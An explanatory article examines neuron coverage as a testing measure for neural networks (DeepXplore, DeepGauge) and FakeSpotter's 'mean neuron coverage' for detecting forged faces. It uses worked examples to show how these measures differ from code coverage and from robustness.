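# Mean neuron coverage and the robustness of forgery detectors

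## Neurons, coverage and forgery detectors

Neuron coverage, a measure from software testing, is the share of a neural network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *DeepXplore* as a counterpart to code coverage, which testers of ordinary programs have used since the 1960s. In *FakeSpotter*, Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea to detect AI-generated faces. Their detector counts active neurons inside a face-recognition network, using a method they called mean neuron coverage (MNC), and they reported that the detector was robust. Whether coverage is related to that robustness depends on what "coverage" and "robustness" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one sense.

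### Neurons and activation values

A neural network is a sequence of layers made up of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each value Nᵢ from the previous layer by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function σ. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) writes this as σ(Σ wᵢNᵢ + b). The result is the neuron's activation value for a given input to the network. A very common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

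This example network is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three ReLU neurons, followed by a single output neuron without ReLU. A positive output means one label, and a negative output means the other.

| Neuron | Sum before ReLU | Value for input A = (2, 1) | Value for input B = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
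| Hidden 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden 2 | x₂ − x₁ | 0 | 2 |
| Hidden 3 | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output | 2h₁ − h₂ + h₃ (no ReLU) | 2.5 | −1 |

The three hidden values are h₁, h₂ and h₃. The network gives input A the first label and input B the second, using different sets of neurons. Hidden neuron 2 contributes nothing to the result for A, and hidden neuron 1 contributes nothing to the result for B.

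In a real network, a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. Pei and colleagues describe how the early layers of an image classifier come to respond to edges and colours and the late layers to things like noses and wheels, though they warn that one cannot always match a single neuron to a single feature.

Networks for images and sound mostly use convolutional layers, where it is less obvious what counts as one neuron. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a kernel, across the input and computes one value at each position. The grid of values from one kernel is a feature map. Every position in the map uses the same weights and bias. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) treats this sharing as the defining difference from an ordinary layer. One can therefore count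 either each position or the whole map as a neuron. With 64 kernels and 100 × 100 positions, the first convention gives 640,000 neurons and the second gives 64. Coverage studies differ in which convention they use, and percentages from the two are not comparable.

### Code coverage

In ordinary software, code coverage is the share of a program that its tests execute. The simplest version is statement coverage, the fraction of executable statements that run at least once. Stricter versions measure whether the tests have taken both the yes and the no branch of each decision.

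Developers measure code coverage because a test cannot find a bug in code it never runs. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, argue that coverage is mainly useful for showing which code is untested. Low coverage guarantees that large parts of a product go untested, and a developer can look at the uncovered lines and decide whether that matters. Google computes coverage for one billion lines of code a day, according to *Code coverage at Google*. Aviation rules require a strict form of coverage for the most critical airborne software.

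A high number guarantees much less, because a test can run a faulty line without anything going visibly wrong. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, give an example. A method called `adjacent` should return true when two intervals touch without overlapping. It has a single line:

`return (end == o.start || o.end == start) && !overlaps(o);`

The original test checks a touching pair of intervals, 0–10 and 10–20, and an overlapping pair, 0–10 and 5–20. The test runs the line, so its statement coverage is 100%. If the programmer had typed `end <= o.start` by mistake, both checks would still pass. A third check, on the separated intervals 0–10 and 15–20, would expose the mistake because the faulty method returns true for them, but it would cover no new branch and leave the coverage figure unchanged.

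Rahman and colleagues took eleven Java projects and forced each covered branch outcome to go the other way. For 18% of the covered outcomes, no test failed. Not all of these cases were due to bad testing. In a sample of 22, about a third of the changes made no difference to the program's results, so no test could have detected them.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested whether suites with higher coverage catch more faults overall. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, they assembled 31,000 random test suites for five large Java programs and counted how many mutants, or small artificial faults, each suite caught. Bigger suites both cover more code and catch more faults, which makes coverage look like a better predictor of fault detection than it is. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between the two was only low to moderate. They concluded that coverage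 helps to find under-tested code but is a poor target.

That result may not carry over to every kind of test. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the analysis on about 101,000 tests written by language models. When the model had received correct code and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, some coverage measures helped to compare models, even at equal suite size. When the code already contained the bug, coverage became unreliable. A test can raise coverage without exposing the bug if it runs the buggy line and records the line's wrong output as the expected answer. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage clustered near 100%, so it varied too little to separate good suites from bad ones. Its correlation with the share of mutants caught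 was just 0.11.

Neural networks need a different measure of coverage because their behaviour depends mostly on their weights, not on the program text. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons, so they proposed counting activated neurons. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe the field that followed as based on the assumption that exercising more of a model's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up. The record of code coverage is a reason to test that assumption.

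### What a forgery detector does

A forgery detector labels an image, video or voice recording as real or forged. *DeepFakes and Beyond* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of face forgery: a wholly invented face, one person's face swapped onto another, an edited attribute such as hair colour or glasses, and a changed expression. Older detectors looked for traces that a camera or editing program leaves in the file, while newer ones mostly learn the difference between real and forged media from examples.

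Inside, a detector usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the label is "forged". Suppose a detector scores ten files:

- five forged files: 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30
- five real files: 0.65, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05

The false negative rate is the share of forged files that the detector labels as real. The false positive rate is the share of real files that it labels as forged. Accuracy is the share of all files that it labels correctly.

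| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 80% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 80% |
| 0.20 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 70% |

The first two rows have the same accuracy but quite different errors. Accuracy also depends on the mix of files. With the threshold at 0.68 and the same error rates, the detector would be 99.6% accurate on a batch of 1,000 files with 10 forgeries, even though it would miss four of the forgeries, while labelling every file "real" would be 99% accurate.

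Two other measures don't require fixing a threshold in advance. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false negative and false positive rates are equal, here 20%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen forged file scores above a randomly chosen real one. The ten files make 25 such pairs, and the forged file scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Papers on detection vary in which of these measures they report, and Tolosana and colleagues complain that this makes their results hard to compare.

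AUC depends only on how a detector ranks files, so a stable AUC is not enough to show that the detector is robust. If compressing the ten files halved every score, the ranking would not change and the AUC would still be 0.88. But the highest forged score would now be 0.475, and a detector with its threshold still at 0.50 would miss every forgery.

### Three kinds of robustness

Perturbation robustness is how well a detector keeps its accuracy when files go through ordinary processing such as compression, resizing, blur or noise. Poor robustness is a weakness even without an attacker, because social networks compress and resize whatever people upload. Tolosana and colleagues describe a detector by Yu and colleagues that reached 99.5% accuracy but seemed to perform poorly on images altered by noise, blur, cropping and compression unless its makers retrained it on such images.

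Adversarial robustness is a detector's ability to withstand changes that an opponent picks to cause an error. This is a harder test than random noise, which mostly pushes a score up or down a little, because an opponent can search for the one small change that pushes the score across the threshold. Good results against random noise therefore do not carry over to adversarial changes. Wang and colleagues call compression, resizing, blur and noise "perturbation attacks", although no attacker chooses the changes in their experiments. They mention noise designed to evade their detector only in their discussion, as a possibility.

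An attacker can also remove the traces that detectors rely on. Neves and colleagues, covered in the same survey, removed the statistical fingerprint that image generators leave in their pictures. Their best detector had an equal error rate of 0.3% on a set of ordinary generated faces and 4.5% on the set with the fingerprints removed. The two sets also came from different generators, so removing the fingerprints may not explain the whole difference.

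The third kind of robustness is generalization to new generators, meaning those that supplied no training examples. A detector that has learned the quirks of one generator can fail on files from another, even if the files haven't been compressed or attacked. Retraining on samples from the new generator is a sensible remedy, but the detector's performance afterward doesn't measure generalization, because the generator is no longer new to it.

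### Describing a test set and describing one input

"Coverage" is ambiguous too. In the small network above, a hidden neuron counts as activated when its value is above 0. Input A activates neurons 1 and 3, and input B activates neurons 2 and 3.

Neuron coverage, in the sense of Pei and colleagues, is a property of a whole test set and measures how much of the network the set exercises. A alone covers two thirds of the hidden layer, and adding B covers the rest. A second copy of A would add nothing.

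Somebody building a detector wants to know what pattern of activity an input produces, so as to distinguish it from other inputs. If the pattern is just the number of active neurons in the layer, A and B both produce a count of two. The detector therefore can't use the count to distinguish them, even though together they cover the hidden layer completely.

Mean neuron coverage (MNC) is the number of neurons in a layer whose output for a given input exceeds that layer's average output over the training data. The "mean" is this threshold. Despite its name, MNC describes a single input, not how much of a network a test set activates. Wang and colleagues pass the counts from all the monitored layers to a small classifier, which labels the face as real or fake. *DeepSonar* (2020) likewise uses layer-by-layer neuron activity to tell fake voices from real ones.

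The two quantities also differ in what a high value means. Testers hope that more coverage is better. A high MNC in some layer only makes a face different from one with a low MNC, not better tested or safer, and the classifier has to learn whether that difference goes with forgery. Wang and colleagues drew on the testing literature for their idea and presented the step from there to detection as a conjecture, which needs its own evidence. Finding that high-coverage test sets expose more failures would not show that neuron counts separate real faces from fake ones, nor would a successful detector show that testers should aim for high coverage.

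## Neuron coverage of a test set in DeepXplore

DeepXplore is a program that searches for inputs on which neural networks make mistakes. Pei and colleagues wanted the search to reach parts of a network that ordinary test data leave unused, and they introduced neuron coverage to measure how much of the network it reached. They tried DeepXplore on fifteen networks that classified handwritten digits, photographs, PDF files or Android apps, or steered a car from camera images.

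### The definition

Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated when its output is above a threshold t, and define neuron coverage as the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. Their example is a toy network of eight neurons that sorts pictures into cars and faces. With t = 0, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight, so the coverage is 5/8 = 0.625.

The formula printed in their paper doesn't match this definition. Write N for the set of neurons, T for the set of test inputs and out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on input x. The printed formula amounts to

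NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for all x in T}| / |N|

which counts a neuron only if every test input activates it. The definition in words needs

NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The two formulas give the same number for a single picture, such as the red car, but can move in opposite directions as more inputs are added. In the small network from the previous section, adding input B to input A raised the hidden layer's coverage from 2/3 to 3/3. With "for all", adding a test could never raise coverage, and here it would fall from 2/3 to 1/3 because only neuron 3 is active for both inputs.

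The "for all" in the formula is almost certainly a mistake. DeepXplore's pseudocode keeps a record of the neurons activated so far and picks its next target from the rest. Gao (2018), in the seminar slides *Summary on DeepXplore*, concluded from this that the formula should read "there exists". The results also support this reading, since coverage on one digit classifier rises from 32.7% for ten test images to 57.7% for the whole test set, which couldn't happen if every image had to activate a neuron for it to count as covered. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) use "there exists" in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, but the "for all" version still appears in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025).

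### Threshold and rescaling

The tester chooses t, and the choice matters a great deal. Pei and colleagues use 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* gives the coverage of standard test sets at four thresholds. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 are small digit classifiers, and ResNet20 classifies small colour photographs.

| Network | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
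|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 61.9% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 96.1% | 85.7% | 74.0% | 67.1% |
| ResNet20 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 14.0% |

Within each row, the network and test images stay the same. ResNet20's coverage is almost complete at a threshold of 0.5 but very low at 0.75, so a coverage percentage is hard to interpret without its threshold.

A fixed threshold also runs into the problem that layers differ in the range of their outputs. A value of 0.75 might be tiny in one layer and out of reach in another. Where the ranges differ, Pei and colleagues therefore rescale the outputs of each layer to run from 0 to 1, separately for each input:

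scaled output = (output − layer minimum) / (layer maximum − layer minimum)

In the small network, the hidden outputs are (1, 0, 0.5) for input A and (0, 2, 1) for input B. Rescaling doesn't change A's values, but B's become (0, 1, 0.5). With t = 0.75, A activates only neuron 1 and B activates only neuron 2. Neuron 3 has a scaled value of 0.5 for both inputs, although its actual output is twice as high for B. Its output for B is 1, the same as neuron 1's output for A, yet neuron 1 counts as activated and neuron 3 doesn't, because each output is scaled relative to the others in its layer.

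In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) object to the rescaling because a scaled value of 0.3 means different things for different inputs, and because scaling discards how strongly one input activates a neuron compared with another input. They also object to using a single threshold for every neuron. Some neurons have a large average output that hardly varies, while others stay close to zero. If the threshold is slightly above the usual range of a neuron whose output stays near zero, that neuron looks untestable. FakeSpotter later used a separate threshold for each layer.

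### What counts as a neuron

Pei and colleagues list 52 neurons for LeNet-1 and 14,888 for VGG-16, a large classifier of photographs. These totals are far too small to include every position in each feature map. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 alone has 64 maps of 224 × 224 positions, or about 3.2 million values.

Counting each whole map as one neuron gives exactly the published total for VGG-16, provided that the pooling layers, which shrink the maps, count as well:

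- convolutional layers: 4,224 maps
- pooling layers: 1,472 maps
- fully connected layers, where each neuron has a single output: 4,096 + 4,096 + 1,000 = 9,192 neurons

VGG-19 has three more convolutional layers with 1,280 feature maps between them, which brings the sum to 16,168, also the published figure. LeNet-1's 52 neurons can be counted as 4 + 4 + 12 + 12 for its convolutional and pooling layers, plus 10 for each of two final steps. Pei and colleagues also use "filters" and "neurons" interchangeably, labeling results "neurons per layer" when they vary the number of filters (kernels) in each convolutional layer. So a neuron in DeepXplore is a whole feature map in the convolutional part of a network and a single unit elsewhere.

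Other studies differ in smaller ways. The coverage percentages in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* fit totals of 42 neurons for LeNet-1 and 258 for LeNet-5. Both totals are ten fewer than in DeepXplore, presumably because the paper leaves out the ten output neurons.

A feature map holds many values, which must be reduced to one number before comparison with t. The coverage function in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*, part of a deep-learning framework, averages the values over all positions. This favours maps that respond across the whole image. A map with a value of 1 at one position in a hundred and 0 elsewhere averages 0.01, so it would exceed only the lowest thresholds, even if the response at that one position had detected an eye or a wheel.

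### Ten inputs against a full test set

To compare neuron coverage with code coverage, Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of the fifteen networks, with t = 0.75. The ten inputs executed every line of the Python code for every network, but neuron coverage never exceeded 33.1%.

| Task (three networks each) | Neuron coverage from ten inputs |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
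| Photographs | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Driving | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
| Malicious PDF files | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Malicious Android apps | 16.8%, 10.0%, 28.6% |

All 10,000 images in the MNIST digit test set raised coverage to 57.7% on LeNet-1, 76.4% on LeNet-4 and 83.6% on LeNet-5. LeNet-5 had the lowest coverage of the three after ten images and the highest after 10,000. The full set of PDF files reached 100% coverage on the PDF networks, so further tests could not raise it.

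Pei and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that neuron coverage is a much better measure than code coverage. The comparison does rule out code coverage, but a measure can vary between test sets in ways that don't matter for finding errors. For the variation to matter, there must be some link between the neurons and what the network has learned.

As evidence for such a link, DeepXplore ran 200 pairs of images through LeNet-5, half showing the same digit and half showing different digits, and counted the activated neurons that the two images in each pair had in common.

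| Pair | Average activated per image, of 268 | Average shared |
|---|---|---|
| Same digit | 84.1 | 74.2 |
| Different digits | 83.6 | 45.9 |

Two images of the same digit shared about 88% of their activated neurons, while two images of different digits shared about 55%. Images of different digits therefore activated more neurons in total, about 121 per pair compared with 94. This is decent evidence that a test set with more kinds of input gets higher coverage, at least on one small network.

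Pei and colleagues go further and treat each neuron as a separate rule the network has learned, so that coverage estimates how many rules the tests exercise. The pairs don't establish this, because the same overlaps could arise if neurons worked in groups and no single neuron represented anything in particular. Gao calls the idea of one feature per neuron "questionable".

### Searching for disagreement and coverage together

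DeepXplore needs no labels because it tests several networks built for the same task. If they disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong. The search starts from an ordinary input that all the networks put in the same class c. DeepXplore picks one network at random and one neuron that no test has activated so far, then changes the input in small steps to increase

(the other networks' probabilities for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's probability for c) + λ₂ × (the neuron's output)

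The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. In Gao's example, three networks give a picture probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 of being a car. If DeepXplore picks the third network and λ₁ is 2, the first two parts come to 0.7 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.3. If small changes to the picture lower the third network's probability to 0.4 and leave the others unchanged, the sum rises to 0.7, and the third network may by then have switched to another class. DeepXplore keeps the picture once the networks disagree. It limits the changes to keep the inputs realistic, and in most of the image experiments it can only make the whole picture brighter or darker.

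Starting from 2,000 inputs, the program found between 789 and 2,000 such disagreements for each network. We can learn little about coverage from these large numbers, because the first two parts of the sum directly reward disagreement. Pei and colleagues switched off the coverage part by setting λ₂ to 0 in three experiments on digits, with t = 0.25.

| Experiment | Neuron coverage, without → with the coverage part | Average distance from the starting image | Disagreements found |
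|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

Aiming for coverage raised it by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues argue that the greater diversity of inputs justifies this loss, and that the number of disagreements is a poor measure because one can produce many near-copies of the same failure. The second point seems right, but their measure of diversity is weaker. It adds up the pixel differences between each generated image and its original, rather than between the generated images. When only brightness can change, a larger distance mostly means a stronger change in brightness, and the failures needn't have different causes.

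DeepXplore could also reach 100% neuron coverage in about 7 seconds from nine starting images on the digit networks, and in about 44 seconds from 35 images on the photograph networks. Gao points out that Pei and colleagues state no threshold for this result. Their general settings would make the threshold 0, the easiest to meet. They also left out the fully connected layers of the digit, photograph and driving networks, because some neurons there are very hard to activate. In VGG-16 those layers hold 9,192 of the 14,888 neurons, so 100% coverage means covering only the other 38% of the network's neurons.

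Finally, Pei and colleagues retrained the three digit classifiers with 100 of DeepXplore's inputs added to the training data. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. The gain can't be attributed to coverage alone, because DeepXplore's images differ from the others in more than coverage.

### Whether adversarial inputs stand out

Pei and colleagues also compared the neuron coverage of equal numbers of inputs from three sources: DeepXplore, random selection from the test set, and an adversarial method that makes tiny changes to an image. Averaged over the networks and thresholds, DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the random ones and 33.2% more than the adversarial ones.

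The two percentages are close, so adversarial inputs, which are built to fool a network, had almost the same coverage as random ones. Pei and colleagues don't specify whether they mean percentage points or relative increases, but it makes little difference here. Adversarial inputs covered 1.2 points more than random ones if the figures are percentage points, or about 1% more neurons if they are relative increases.

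Ma and colleagues found the same thing in a more direct comparison. They measured the coverage of an ordinary test set, then added an equal number of adversarial images made from it and measured again. They tested four kinds of attack on three digit classifiers, and three of the four on two photograph classifiers, at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Coverage was almost unchanged in every case. At a threshold of 0 it had almost no room to rise, because it was almost 100% in all cases, according to the companion website to *DeepGauge*. At higher thresholds it could have risen, but the adversarial images activated hardly any neurons that the ordinary images had missed.

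So a test set's neuron coverage doesn't show whether it contains adversarial inputs, and adding inputs that make the network fail needn't raise coverage. Other measures of neuron activity might still detect such inputs. For example, an adversarial image could activate a very unusual combination of neurons without raising coverage if other images had already activated each of those neurons separately.

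### The DeepGauge criteria

To remedy this, Ma and colleagues replaced the common threshold with a range for each neuron. They ran the training data through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output. For example, a neuron might have a range of 0 to 10 and produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12 on four test inputs.

**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides the range into k equal sections and gives the share of sections that the tests reach. With k = 5, each section is two units wide. The outputs 1, 3 and 3.5 fall into two of them, so the neuron's coverage is 2/5. A network's coverage is the average over its neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) restates the criterion more strictly, counting a neuron as covered only if the tests reach all its sections, so this neuron would not count.

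**Neuron boundary coverage** is the share of regions outside the neurons' training ranges that the tests reach. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest. Here the output of 12 reaches the upper region, so the neuron scores 1/2. **Strong neuron activation coverage** is the share of neurons that some test pushes above their highest training output.

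**Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. It requires no threshold or range. In the small network from earlier, neuron 1 is the most active for A and neuron 2 for B, so the hidden layer's top-1 coverage is 2/3.

These criteria responded to adversarial images, but plain neuron coverage had not. The figures below are for LeNet-4, before and after Ma and colleagues added images from JSMA, an attack that changes a few selected pixels.

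| Criterion | Ordinary test set | With adversarial images added |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection (k = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% |
| Boundary | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Strong activation | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| Top-k (k = 1) | 62.2% | 66.2% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that higher coverage by their criteria potentially means a better chance of finding defects, but caution that it doesn't guarantee finding new ones. The second test set is twice as large as the first, and extra inputs can only raise coverage or leave it unchanged. They didn't add 10,000 more ordinary images to see how much of the rise came from size. This matters most for the k-multisection figure, because each image can reach at most one of a neuron's 10,000 sections, and almost any new image is likely to reach a few new sections across the network. The rise in strong activation is harder to explain by size. Images from another attack,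 CW, also doubled the test set and left strong activation at 13.5%. However, CW makes very small changes, so its images are nearly copies of the originals, and we can't infer from them what new ordinary images would have done.

The effect of size is clearest in a related count, the number of different combinations of top-k neurons across all layers. On ResNet-50, a photograph classifier with about 94,000 neurons, 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 combinations. Adding 5,000 adversarial images from either of two attacks raised the number to 9,998. Nearly every image had its own combination, so the count mostly reflected the number of images.

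## How FakeSpotter defines mean neuron coverage

FakeSpotter counts the active neurons in each layer of a face-recognition network as the network processes a picture. A neuron is active if its output exceeds a threshold set separately for its layer. Wang and colleagues reject DeepXplore's single threshold for the whole network as "too rough" because each layer has its own role in representing a picture.

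### The two formulas

Take a layer l with a set of neurons N, and a set T of training images, some real and some fake. Write out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on image x. The layer's threshold is its average output:

ξ(l) = (sum of out(n, x) over all n in N and all x in T) / (|N| × |T|)

Here |N| is the number of neurons in the layer and |T| is the number of training images. The average runs over neurons and images together, so every neuron in the layer has the same threshold. The mean neuron coverage of the layer for an image x is then

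MNC(l, x) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > ξ(l)}|

or in words, the number of neurons in the layer whose output for x is above the threshold.

MNC is a count, not a percentage, so it is a whole number between 0 and the number of neurons in the layer. The only mean involved is the threshold. An MNC of 30 would be almost half of a layer with 64 neurons but less than 1% of a layer with 4,096. Wang and colleagues use the name for both the count and the rule that sets the threshold, which makes it harder to follow.

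FakeSpotter's second formula has a misplaced "for all", much like the one in DeepXplore's formula. Taken literally, it requires every neuron in the layer to exceed the threshold, so the count could only be zero or the whole layer. The surrounding text makes clear that FakeSpotter compares each neuron with the threshold separately.

### From a face to a list of counts

The face-recognition network in the final version of FakeSpotter is VGG-Face with an architecture called ResNet50. It comes already trained to recognise people. FakeSpotter ignores its answer about who is in the picture and uses only the activity inside it, in these steps:

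1. Run all the training images through the network and compute ξ(l) for each convolutional and each fully connected layer.
2. Go through the training images again with the thresholds fixed, and count the neurons above the threshold in each layer.
3. Write the counts for each image as a list with one number per layer, the layer-count vector.
4. Train a small classifier on these vectors, using the labels "real" and "fake".
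5. For a new face, compute the vector with the same thresholds and give it to the classifier.

The classifier is a neural network with five fully connected layers. For each image generator, Wang and colleagues used 5,000 real and 5,000 fake faces for training and another 1,000 of each for testing, with different people in the training and test sets. The method doesn't use the labels until step 4, so the thresholds come from real and fake faces pooled.

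The vector is a very short description of a face. In an earlier version of FakeSpotter, Wang and colleagues tried three recognition networks:

| Network | Neurons | Layers | Monitored layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 63,000 | 26 | 19 |
| OpenFace | 39,000 | 157 | 38 |
| FaceNet | 163,000 | 426 | 48 |

With one count per monitored layer, a face in VGG-Face becomes 19 numbers.

The classifier probably receives counts, though one line of the algorithm leaves some doubt. When a neuron exceeds the threshold, the algorithm stores the neuron n itself in the record for its layer, which would preserve which neurons were active. An earlier version describes this record as one that "saves" activated neurons, but the conference version changes the word to "counts". Both versions also state in the text that the vector consists of the number of activated neurons in each layer.

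### A worked example

Suppose a layer has four neurons and there are only two training images. The layer outputs (0, 1, 2, 5) for one image and (0, 0, 3, 1) for the other. The eight outputs add up to 12, so the threshold is 12/8 = 1.5.

Now the network processes two new faces:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | MNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 0 | **2** | 1 | **4** | 2 |
| Face B | **3** | 0 | **2** | 0 | 2 |

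The outputs in bold are above 1.5. Both faces have an MNC of 2, although they have no activated neuron in common.

Using the average output as the threshold doesn't guarantee that half the neurons will be active. Only three of the eight training outputs exceed the average of 1.5, because a few large values pull it above most of the others. This is common in ReLU layers, where many outputs are zero.

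### What the count discards

The count doesn't show which neurons are active. In a layer of four neurons, six different pairs can produce an MNC of 2. In a layer of 64, there are about 1.8 billion billion ways for exactly 32 neurons to be active, and all of them have the same MNC.

The count also ignores how strongly each neuron responds. Outputs of (0, 1.6, 0, 1.6) and (0, 200, 0, 400) both give a count of 2. A change in a neuron's output affects the count only if the output crosses the threshold.

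These losses matter less if the faces differ in other layers. Faces A and B have the same count here, but neurons 2 and 4 connect to the next layer through different weights than neurons 1 and 3, so the counts there may well differ. The classifier can also use combinations, such as a high count in an early layer with a low count in a late one. But if a real and a fake face have the same count in every monitored layer, any classifier that uses only these counts must give them the same score, which limits its accuracy.

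Wang and colleagues argue that layer-by-layer activity captures subtle features of a face. That may be true of the full pattern of activity, but the counts don't necessarily preserve those features, and experiments are needed to determine whether they preserve enough of them.

### From one face to a test set

Wang and colleagues don't define MNC for a whole test set. They don't need to, since their detector judges one face at a time. Comparing MNC with the coverage measures from software testing requires such a definition, and there are two obvious candidates.

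The **union** is the share of neurons in the layer that exceed the threshold for at least one test input. This is DeepXplore's neuron coverage with a separate threshold for each layer. The **average share** is the MNC of each input divided by the number of neurons, averaged over the test set. For faces A and B, the union is 4/4 = 100%, and the average share is (2/4 + 2/4)/2 = 50%.

A third face, C, has outputs (1.2, 1.7, 0, 1.3). Only neuron 2 exceeds 1.5, so C's MNC is 1.

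| Test set | Union | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| A and a copy of A | 50% | 50% |
| A and B | 100% | 50% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 42% |

Adding an input can lower the average share, as C does, but never the union. The union is at least as large as the average share and, with k inputs, at most k times as large. A and B reach this upper limit because they activate no neurons in common.

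The union is the natural measure of how much of the layer a test set has exercised. The average share fits the term "mean neuron coverage" better, but it measures how much of the layer a typical input activates. A thousand copies of one face that activates 90% of a layer would have an average share of 90%, even though 999 of them add nothing to the test. So a result about one measure needn't hold for the other.

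The tool DNNCov does something in between. According to *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, it calculates coverage as a union and also records how many tests cover each neuron. The paper's rationale is that, unlike in an ordinary program, almost every test makes almost every neuron do something, so activating a neuron once or a few times may not be enough to expose its different behaviours.

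Such records are enough to calculate the average share. For A and B, each neuron is active in half of the tests, so the average over the neurons is again 50%. The two averages always agree because they count the same pairs of neurons and inputs, one by neuron and the other by input. The records also show how often each neuron is active, which neither measure does. If the test set contains A three times and B once, the union is still 100% and the average share is still 50%, but neurons 2 and 4 are active in three quarters of the tests and neurons 1 and 3 in one quarter.

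Extending either measure to a whole network requires choosing whether to pool all the neurons or average the layers' percentages. If a test set covers all 4 neurons in one layer and 24 of the 96 in another, pooling gives 28/100 = 28%, while averaging gives (100% + 25%)/2 = 62.5%. When layers differ greatly in size, the pooled result depends mostly on the largest ones.

### How the training images set the threshold

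The threshold depends on the mix of real and fake images in the training set. Suppose that the training image with outputs (0, 1, 2, 5) is real and the one with outputs (0, 0, 3, 1) is fake. The average output is 2 for the real image and 1 for the fake one. If a share p of the training images look like the real one and the rest look like the fake one, then

ξ = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 1

Faces A and B still have an MNC of 2 at each of the mixes below, but face C doesn't keep its count.

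| Real images in training set | Threshold | MNC of face C (1.2, 1.7, 0, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 0 |

FakeSpotter's training sets contain equal numbers of real and fake faces, which fixes p, but the fake faces come from different generators. If one generator's faces produce stronger responses than another's, and the thresholds are computed separately for each training set, the same photograph can have different counts depending on which training set was used. Counts are then comparable only if they use the same thresholds. The thresholds stay fixed after training, so the mix of faces the detector is later given does not affect the counts.

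Since the thresholds don't depend on the labels, they may not fall where real and fake faces differ most. Suppose a layer outputs (0, 0, 4, 4) for a typical real face and (1, 1, 3, 3) for a typical fake one. With equal numbers of each, the average output is 2, so the threshold is 2 and both faces have an MNC of 2. A threshold of 0.5 would have separated them, with counts of 2 for the real face and 4 for the fake one, as would a threshold of 3.5, with counts of 2 and 0. At the average, this layer doesn't help distinguish the two faces, though other layers may.

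A few large outputs can also move the threshold a long way. If the 5 in the original training data were a 21, the sum would rise from 12 to 28 and the threshold from 1.5 to 3.5. Face A's count would fall from 2 to 1 and face B's from 2 to 0, though neither face has changed. A median would be steadier, since the median of the eight training outputs is 1 whether that output is 5 or 21.

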